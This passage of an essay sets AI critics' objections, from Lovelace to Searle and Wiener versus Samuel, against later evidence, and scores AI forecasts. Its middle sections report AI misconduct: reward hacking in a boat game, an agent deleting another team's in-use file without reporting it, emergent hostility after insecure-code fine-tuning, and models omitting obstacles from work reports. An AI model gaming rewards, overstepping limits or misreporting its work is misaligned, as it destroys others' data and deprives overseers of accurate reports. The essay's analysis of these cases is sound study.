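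A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues changed the activity inside the network until the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour, leaving the record of moves unchanged. If the network's choice of moves depended on this internal board, its output should now match the moves that were legal on the altered board. It did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity unchanged. The result was just as good for positions that no legal game can reach, which cannot have appeared in the network's training.

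*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network's encoding of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. This lets a much simpler probe read the discs with over 99% accuracy, and lets researchers change a recorded disc by adding a single vector to the network's activations.

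The experiment undermines Bender and Koller's argument that a system that learns only from form would have to memorise its replies. The network built something that works like a board rather than memorising games or replies, because a board is a good way to predict the moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models and present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. That conclusion goes further than their method allows. The method matches the internal states of one model with those of another, which is good evidence that different models settle on a similar layout, but it does not link that layout to a physical board.

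### Orbits without gravity

The strongest reason to doubt that such a network understands Othello comes from giving it a different task. Vafa, Chen and colleagues had already found, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), that good predictions can hide a poor grasp of the situation. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One network found the shortest route 97% of the time, but when detours replaced one turn in ten, fewer than a tenth of its routes were still valid. The street map implied by such a network's directions also had impossible streets and flyovers. Of the Othello networks they tested, the one trained on random games did well, but another that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games often failed to recognise that two openings led to the same position.

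In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by giving each Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and training the networks a little further on a few labelled games. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position, but the networks often did not. For a transformer, the type of network Li and colleagues had used, training on 20 million games beforehand worked no better than starting from random weights. When asked to reproduce the board, a network often got squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves, which was all its original training had required.

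They also ran an experiment close to Guerzhoy's story about the astronomers. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' paths extremely accurately. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance. Its answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Three of the five laws did not include the distance at all. The network had arguably matched Kepler in predicting orbits, but it showed no sign of having learned Newton's law.

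These results and the Othello probe are compatible. The network represents the board and uses it to choose moves, but does not readily use it for anything else. A person who understood the game could say at once who had more discs. It would be rash to extend this to large language models, which learn from far more varied material. Training made a large difference even here, since taxi networks that had learned from random wandering coped with detours much better. People do not always pass such tests either, as a fielder can run to where a ball will land without being able to explain gravity.

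If understanding means having a model of the situation that can be put to new uses, then it comes in degrees and researchers can measure it. These measurements are useful in practice, because the taxi networks with the least coherent maps were the ones that did badly when they met detours. Searle meant something else by understanding. He could do the Othello network's calculations with pencil and paper, and his figures would represent the board, but he would have no idea that he was playing a game.

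### Why the objection persists

Scholars still raise this objection. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) discusses an open letter in which more than 400 scholars reject the use of language models to interpret interviews and similar material, partly because such a system is "incapable of meaning making". The letter's lead author, Tanisha Jowsey, and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Copilot on data that people had already analysed. In one case Copilot supported its themes with eight quotations, but it had invented seven and altered the other. De Paoli blames the design of the test, because the researchers entered all the interviews at once and asked for every stage of the analysis in a single prompt.

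Invented quotations are a serious fault that a better model or procedure might fix, but the letter's complaint would remain even if every quotation were exact. Objections of this kind last partly because no result can refute them. They also last because they concern something real. People know from their own experience that understanding a sentence is different from reciting it, but there is no generally accepted account of the difference. Until there is, Turing's polite convention is a decision about how to treat machines, and one can reasonably decline to extend it to them.

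Searle's argument cannot be used to predict how well a machine will perform, because its premises are compatible with a machine that writes bad Chinese and with one that writes the best novel in the language. They also give no reason to expect that a machine without understanding would be harmless. A critic who wants to predict failure has to add a claim about what a machine needs in order to succeed, as Bender and Koller did, and that claim needs its own evidence. The only way to find out whether the next model will invent quotations is to give it some interviews and check.

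## Wiener and Samuel in 1960: can a machine have aims its makers did not intend?

Searle argued that a machine can do a task perfectly without understanding it. Twenty years earlier, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had warned that a machine might perfectly carry out a task that people were wrong to give it. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave his warning in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and the association's journal, *Science*, published an adapted version in May 1960. That September the journal published a rebuttal by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener used as his main example.

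### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it. He thought this belief made people careless. Many took it to mean that a machine must always stay under human control, so they dismissed the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might come to rule mankind.

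Wiener's evidence came from learning machines, mainly checkers programs that, like Samuel's, adjusted their own scoring. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, and he concluded that it had escaped from its maker's "completely effective control". He accepted that people might in principle come to understand anything such a machine did, but he warned that this might take them years and that the machine would have acted by then.

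Speed was therefore dangerous even in a machine no cleverer than its operators. Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disease. These patients' muscles work, but they cannot stand up because their nerves do not signal the position of their limbs. Similarly, an off switch does not help an operator who does not know when to press it.

Wiener also worried that people would give a machine the wrong purpose. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might go bankrupt making bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Enough real wars to train these machines would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed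 from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win by those rules.

Wiener found the same pattern in old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we must be sure we have given it the purpose we really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

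### Samuel's reply

Samuel called his answer to Wiener a refutation. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He said that it does not work by magic and has no will. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, quotes his next clause, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in", to which Samuel allowed only the exception of an occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derived from them by rules the programmer had specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

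Wiener's argument has four premises:

1. A machine pursues the purpose that people put into it.
2. The purpose they put in may differ from the one they want.
3. A machine that learns may pursue its purpose in ways its makers did not foresee and do not yet understand.
4. It may act too quickly for them to notice the problem and stop it.

He concluded that a machine can do great harm while working exactly as its makers built it. Samuel's reply has three premises:

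1. A machine has no will of its own.
2. Unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.
3. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer chose.

To answer Wiener, Samuel needed the further conclusion that a machine will not work against what its makers intend.

Both men thought a machine's purpose comes from people, and Wiener's argument does not require the machine to have a will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a paper from about 1952 in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines are "not those of an independent will" but come from our own stupidities and shortcomings. One passage in the 1960 article does suggest a struggle between wills. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of duller Roman masters and wrote, "Complete subservience and complete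 intelligence do not go together," but his four premises do not depend on this comparison.

Samuel himself had reported that his checkers program outplayed him, so he and Wiener did not disagree about the facts of checkers. They disagreed about whether a purpose that comes from the programmer must be the one the programmer intended. Samuel inferred that it must. Wiener denied that this follows, and he was right about the logic, since a person addressing an envelope can write the wrong address by mistake.

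Samuel's choice between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion is no better. Human aims grow out of genes, upbringing and experience, yet few people conclude that those aims are illusory or really belong to the parents. A machine's aims might likewise come from ordinary causes and still differ from those of its makers. This shows only that such aims are possible. It took later experiments to show whether machines acquire them in practice.

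### Turing on turning off the power

Nine years before this exchange, Turing had talked about machines taking over. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, he said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than we do. Even if we kept such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

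In another talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were a real possibility. He argued that they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we would have to expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

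Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called this "comic-strip stuff" in 2004, and in 2015 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot described it as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Turing hardly explained why cleverer machines would want control or how they would get it. Wiener's account is more useful because it doesn't assume that machines want control, and it applies to machines less intelligent than people. It also exposes a difficulty with Turing's remark about turning off the power at strategic moments, because someone has to recognise those moments.

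### The boat that went in circles

In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that behaved much as Wiener had feared, though only in a video game. The researchers were using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever brings the highest total. One of their test games was CoastRunners, a motorboat race. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a program with a high score would also finish the race.

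The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle so that it came round just as the targets reappeared. As an invented example, suppose a boat can hit 40 targets on its way to the finish, each worth one point, and the race then ends. A boat in the lagoon gains three points per circle, so after 14 circles it has 42 points, more than any boat that finishes, and it can go on circling. The real program caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it still scored about 20 per cent higher, on average, than human players.

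Samuel could have answered, correctly, that people had put the score into the program and that the boat had no will. But he could not have called the circling a malfunction, because the learning procedure did what its designers had built it to do. If "malfunction" covers every result the designers dislike, his second premise becomes true by definition and no longer reassures anyone. Calling the circling a subsidiary intention does not help much either, because although it followed from the score by rules that people had chosen, it defeated their purpose in choosing them.

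AI agents still take shortcuts of this kind, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from a test with 25 scenarios, each with several variants, and it ran each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

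The rates in Gray Swan's test ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This wide spread suggests that the fault depends heavily on how a developer builds and trains its model, which supports Samuel's view of where a machine's aims come from. OpenAI reported a similar improvement in September 2026, after changing both the data and the grading it used in training. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

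### Bad code and bad advice

A careful engineer might have noticed that the boat's designers had chosen a poor measure. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report an effect that surprised them. They gave finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a little more training, known as fine-tuning, on one narrow task. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for help with a program, followed by code with a security hole and no warning to the user. None of the examples contained opinions about people, politics or AI.

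They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. The main figures here come from Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, as expected from its training. But the fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, it wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and in other cases it gave violent advice.

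In a control experiment, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts. In another control, the examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour then disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The insecure code alone was therefore not responsible. It also mattered whether the examples showed an assistant harming an unsuspecting user or helping a teacher.

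*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also offers an explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that is common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data and is already present in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding it to an untouched model produced the misbehaviour without any bad examples. One can picture the pattern as a character that the model learned to imitate from human writing and that the insecure code brought out.

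If this explanation is correct, Samuel's second premise survives, but not in a way that would have reassured him. The hostility did come from something people had put in, but those people were countless writers who had never heard of the model. The engineers who later trained it to write bad code neither wanted the hostility nor knew the model was capable of it. But the explanation may be too simple. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. A single hidden character would not obviously produce that difference, and researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far.

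Training can have strange side effects even when nothing in the data is harmful. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Betley and colleagues measured the 20% rate on a selected set of questions, so it is not the share of a model's answers that go wrong in ordinary use. The rate depends strongly on the questions asked, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that it shifts substantially when another judge scores the same answers or the threshold for a bad answer changes. Some bad answers may also reflect a general loss of ability. Still, other researchers have found the effect in several models and with other bad data, such as false medical advice, so it is not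 limited to one model or one set of programs.

Critics also object that no company would train a model only on sabotaged code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites work that calls such narrow training an unrealistic stand-in for the real process and recommends mixing in harmless data. This is a fair objection to using the percentages as a forecast. Samuel's inference still fails, because one clear case of unintended conduct is enough to refute it.

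The effect is also fairly easy to reduce. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. One model had learned the task by step eight of training without misbehaving, but was misbehaving by step 40. Stopping training early avoided the problem completely in 71% of cases, and the models kept an average of 93% of their performance on the task.

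Repairing a model afterwards works less well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The bad answers almost vanished in the standard test, but they reappeared on two of the eight questions when an added instruction made the conversation look like a coding task. A developer who ran only the standard test would have believed that the repair had worked. Wiener worried that people would lack the information they needed to correct a machine, and here they could lack it even with plenty of time to look.

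### Work reports that leave out the obstacle

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported results for two models that the company was about to sell, not ones that researchers had deliberately spoiled. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

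An omission like this can do harm. Suppose an accountant asks a model to total the year's invoices, and the file for March is missing. If the model mentions the gap, she can find the file in a minute. If it gives a total for the other eleven months as though it were complete, she has no reason to look. She can still switch the model off, but she has no sign that she should, which puts her in the position of Wiener's patient.

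OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these failures under the heading "Blocker Deception", although an omission can occur without any aim to deceive. One plausible cause is that training rewards reports that look complete. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a related complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, this is the same problem as in the boat race, with a grader in place of the game's score. But this is one commentator's impression, and Gray Swan's test, in which the same model had the lowest rate of reward hacking, suggests otherwise.

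OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Samuel would have expected this, since the behaviour changed when people changed the input. But OpenAI had to find the fault through testing before it could write the instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic about the scores that stayed level. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes a similar score to mean that developers are losing ground.

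### No will required

None of these experiments shows that a machine has a lasting will of its own. The insecure-code models gave acceptable answers to most of the questions, and a hostile reply in one conversation does not show that a model is pursuing any aim in the next. The boat had a consistent aim, but only the one its reward defined, and a model that does not mention a missing file may have no aim beyond finishing the task. The experiments therefore do not refute Samuel's first premise. If by "will" he meant an inner capacity that a machine could lack however it behaved, no experiment of this kind could refute it.

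His third premise has held up less well. The people who trained the model did not intend the hostile answers, and they specified no rule that derived those answers from their intentions. A machine's conduct still comes from its design and training. But designers can find out whether that conduct matches their intentions only by testing the machine, and sometimes, as with the repaired GPT-4o, they have to test it in the right setting.

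### Wiener's own record

Several of Wiener's predictions have turned out to be wrong. In a 1949 draft article for The New York Times, he warned of factories with almost no employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". More than 75 years later, mass unemployment has not followed, and Pessimists Archive concludes that his prophecies did not come true. He had also underrated computers. Samuel points out that in the early 1950s Wiener thought they could not store and process information, and these became their main uses.

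In 1981, Samuel called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified". Computers had done far more good than harm by then, but few of them learned from experience, and those few seldom controlled anything important. Their record was therefore a test of only a small part of Wiener's argument, which was mainly about learning machines that act too fast for anyone to step in.

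Wiener exaggerated how often things would go badly. He wrote that "disastrous results are to be expected" wherever people share a task with an agency essentially foreign to them. People have since given computers countless incomplete instructions, and the usual result has been a nuisance that somebody notices and fixes. The evidence supports his account of how a stated purpose can differ from the real one, but it does not show that the outcome will be catastrophic. He expected the worst from machines whose actions are "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene, but the boat race, the insecure-code experiments and OpenAI's tests all took place where people could look at the result and start again.

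## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. The neural network case has two rows because it contains two objections made nineteen years apart. A hidden premise is an assumption that an argument needs but its author did not defend. The last column gives the number of years from the critic's publication to the event that settled all or part of the matter.

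| Objection | Kind of claim | Hidden premise | Verdict | Deciding evidence | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lovelace, 1843: a machine cannot originate anything | Limit in principle, as later readers took it | Whoever knows the instructions knows what will come of them | Refuted in its general form | Checkers program, 1959; unit distance proof, 2026 | 116; 183 |
| Lucas, 1961: no machine equals a mind | Limit in principle | A mind can know that the system matching it is consistent | Argument refuted, conclusion open | Putnam's criticism, 1960 | 0 |
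| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program can tell which "pen" is meant | Limit of a method, stated as a limit in principle | People must write the knowledge into the machine | Vindicated in part | Programs that learned from text, 2019 | 59 |
| Dreyfus, 1965: intelligence does not reduce to rules | Limit of a method, extended to all digital computers | A digital computer can use only rules that people can state | Vindicated in part | Chess, 1997; go, 2016; conversation, 2025 | 32; 51; 60 |
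| Minsky and Papert, 1969: perceptrons cannot judge whole figures | Limit of a method | Networks with more layers will do little better | Theorems correct, guess refuted | Backpropagation, 1986 | 17 |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988: networks do not combine ideas reliably | Limit of a method | Training cannot supply what built-in symbols supply | Vindicated in part | Failure on new combinations, 2018; success after other training, 2023 | 30; 35 |
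| Searle, 1980: running a program is not understanding | Claim about inner nature | The man in the room would notice any understanding in it | Untouched by performance | None | Open after 46 |
| Samuel, 1960: a machine will not work against its makers' intentions | Limit in principle | A purpose that people put in is the purpose they meant | Refuted | Boat race program, 2016 | 56 |

Critics who were partly right usually observed something true but relied on an unstated assumption that was false. Bar-Hillel, for example, was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down.

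### Five kinds of evidence

The most conclusive evidence against a claim that no machine can do a task is a machine that does it, because one working example refutes the claim whatever argument was behind it. Machines refuted the general version of Lovelace's claim, Bar-Hillel's claim about every imaginable program, and Dreyfus's claims about chess, go and language in this way. The circling boat also refuted Samuel's claim, though its makers did not want the behavior. Such evidence covers only what the machine did, so Deep Blue's win left open how Kasparov chose his moves.

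Finding a fault in an objection's reasoning is quicker, since nobody has to build anything. This method defeated the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, and Papert used it against Dreyfus's claim of a limit in principle. Armstrong and colleagues point out another gap in Lucas's argument. He treats a program on a real computer as an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every consequence of its axioms, which no actual program or person has done. Lucas's conclusion may still be true even though his argument fails.

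New methods account for most of the split verdicts in the table. Backpropagation made deeper networks trainable, and programs began to learn from text, but the old methods were still as limited as the critics had said. Nobody can schedule the arrival of new methods. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which reaches a goal given enough work and money, from insight, which requires a new idea. Managers predict grind fairly well. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a goal whose date nobody could forecast. Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve years later.

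Sometimes a machine passes a test and the result proves less than people expected. Young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have got to the core of human intellect, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). But Deep Blue won mainly by searching, and it could do nothing but play chess. The Turing test has a similar weakness. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that it tests whether people think a computer behaves like another person, and does not directly test whether the computer behaves intelligently.

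Loss of interest is the weakest evidence for or against an objection. It ended the objections from theology and telepathy, but it did not end any of the seven cases as a whole. It settled one part of Dreyfus's case in practice, when researchers gave up writing rules for ordinary language although nobody had proved that rules could never work. It can also mislead, as it did when most researchers left neural networks in the 1960s. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Many had become cautious because earlier forecasts had failed, so their silence is not evidence of a limit on what machines can do.

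### Mistakes that recur

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus each watched one method fail and concluded that no digital computer could succeed. Many readers of Minsky and Papert overgeneralized in the same way from theorems about networks that had one trained layer. Enthusiasts overgeneralized too, but from success. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and the IBM designer Nathaniel Rochester proposed the 1956 summer study at Dartmouth College that introduced the term "artificial intelligence". The four could capture part of a concept such as learning in a formal model and, as Armstrong and colleagues read the proposal, inferred that they could capture all of it.

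Another mistake is to treat "I cannot imagine how" as "impossible". A failure of imagination is decent evidence about the near future, because a method that no expert can imagine is unlikely to be working next year. Bar-Hillel's forecast for the "foreseeable future" held for more than half a century. But a failure of imagination is poor evidence that something will never happen, since the critic would need to know that undiscovered methods will fail too. It can be poor evidence even about the next month, as when Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could do simple sums and GPT-3 was doing them before they presented their paper.

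Failing to see an obstacle is no better a guide. In 1955 computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so the Dartmouth group had little reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone who expected human-level AI from such machines was assuming that most of the processing in a human brain is wasted.

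### When it is fair to change the test

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) observes that when critics belittle a task a machine has just mastered, they can seem to be redefining intelligence to exclude the most advanced machine. The paper also offers a more charitable reading, that people revise their tests because they now understand intelligence better. Both happen, so each revision needs to be judged separately.

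A recent example concerns ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. The solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model did well on these puzzles. Within weeks *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task that people can. The paper proposed a harder benchmark, in which a system would face any type of goal in any type of simulated world. No world would be repeated, so the system could not rely on having already learned how one worked.

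The proposal has some merit because it depends on a distinction between skill and intelligence that Chollet drew in 2019, long before o3 existed, so nobody invented it to explain the result away. But no human can pursue every goal in every world, so a machine's failure to do so would not show that it lacks something people have. The paper also suggests starting with simpler worlds, and a version that people pass and machines fail would be far more informative.

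A critic can legitimately revise a test if they can name a way to pass the old one without the ability it was supposed to measure. The revision is much more convincing if somebody pointed out that weakness in advance, as Hofstadter did in 2011 when he warned Davis that the prize for Levesque's Winograd schema challenge would attract brute-force techniques. People should also be able to meet the new standard. Even when the revision is fair, anyone who said that no machine would pass the old test was wrong, however poor that test turns out to be.

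The Turing test is a less clear case of moving standards than it seems. According to Gonçalves, McCarthy and Minsky never considered running one. Practical contests grew out of a later reading of Turing's paper. Joseph Weizenbaum encouraged that reading in 1966 when he called his ELIZA experiment a striking form of Turing's test. A researcher who is unimpressed by GPT-4.5's success is therefore not necessarily abandoning a standard the field had set itself. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes keeping the test but standardising the conditions and requiring more than human-like conversation.

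### The enthusiasts' early forecasts

Muehlhauser found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. He was checking the common belief that AI researchers have always promised too much, so we should discount what they say now. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article, which gets Turing's first name wrong ("Ronald"), is not a reliable source.

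Other forecasts from those years are genuine. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years away. By 1970 he was forecasting a machine far cleverer than any human for about 1994, give or take ten years, which was some fifteen years later than his earlier date.

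Less famous researchers were more careful. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Few people would say that such a system existed in 1992, or even in 2022, so the largest group made the best prediction. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs with a specialist's rules for one narrow job. The field therefore had one large failure, from which many of the people involved learned, rather than a promise of human-level AI that failed every decade.

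It would have been hard to know at the time whom to believe. Armstrong and colleagues compare the Dartmouth proposal with Dreyfus's paper of 1965. The Dartmouth group included the founder of information theory and people who had built computers. They had divided the problem sensibly into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Dreyfus was an outsider with no expertise in computing who contradicted the experts dogmatically. The Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by any reasonable measure, but its predictions were much worse. Research on expert judgement suggests that this is because experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and forecasting AI offers neither.

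### Predictions with dates, and who scores them

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his criticism testable by publishing dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promising to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) also reviewed 21 forecasts for driverless cars that he had collected in 2017, and found that twelve had passed their dates without being fulfilled. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his own predictions "held up pretty well" and were on the whole slightly too optimistic.

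That is a good record, but the scoring makes it look better than it is. Many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which count as correct if the event happens late or never. For example, he gave 2027 as the earliest year in which electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a success here, but they are a form of deep learning. In 2021 he had listed GPT-3, an early large language model, among the year's "overhyped stupidities".

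The hardest case to score is the driverless taxi. Brooks predicted that a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032, and Waymo appears to run one already. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) classes such cases as "hemming and hawing", because Waymo's staff can step in remotely. He was already excluding cars with remote drivers in January 2019, so he did not simply invent the rule after the event. But he relaxes it for another prediction, about taxis in fifty cities, where he is confident of being right either way.

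Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on who does the scoring. Kurzweil, an inventor and one of AI's best-known enthusiasts, made many predictions in 1999 for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order, allowing two years' grace. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, which is impressive for such specific claims. In reviews that he commissioned, Kurzweil scored 94% (102 out of 108) and 86% (127 out of 147).

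Critics and those who warn of AI's dangers also grade their own predictions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Such a score means more when the predictions were risky, and Marcus doubts that many people would publicly dispute his first for 2026, that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within about three years, made riskier claims. The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and finds three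 major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided.

### A tournament that underestimated AI

Forecasting tournaments avoid self-scoring because the organisers fix the questions in advance. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

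| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens. But if the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures. They were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them, so it is fairer to count one large surprise than four. The superforecasters did not underrate technology in general, as they were too optimistic about clean technology. They expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the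 air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

People who already expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Even they underestimated the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how worried the public would be.

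More recent forecasts have also lagged behind progress. In spring 2026, a panel predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could finish 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

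In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The best forecasters did not lean towards either side, so trusting them would not settle the disagreement.

### Why counting failed objections misleads

The popular argument that today's critics of machine intelligence must be wrong because past critics always were relies on a biased record. A machine can disprove the claim that machines will never do something by doing it, but no amount of waiting can confirm the claim. A list of "never" claims that experience has settled will therefore contain only failures, even if most of the claims ever made are true. The bias is reversed for enthusiasts who say "some day", since experience can confirm their claims but never disprove them. Only claims with dates can be settled either way, and enthusiasts have often been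 wrong about those.

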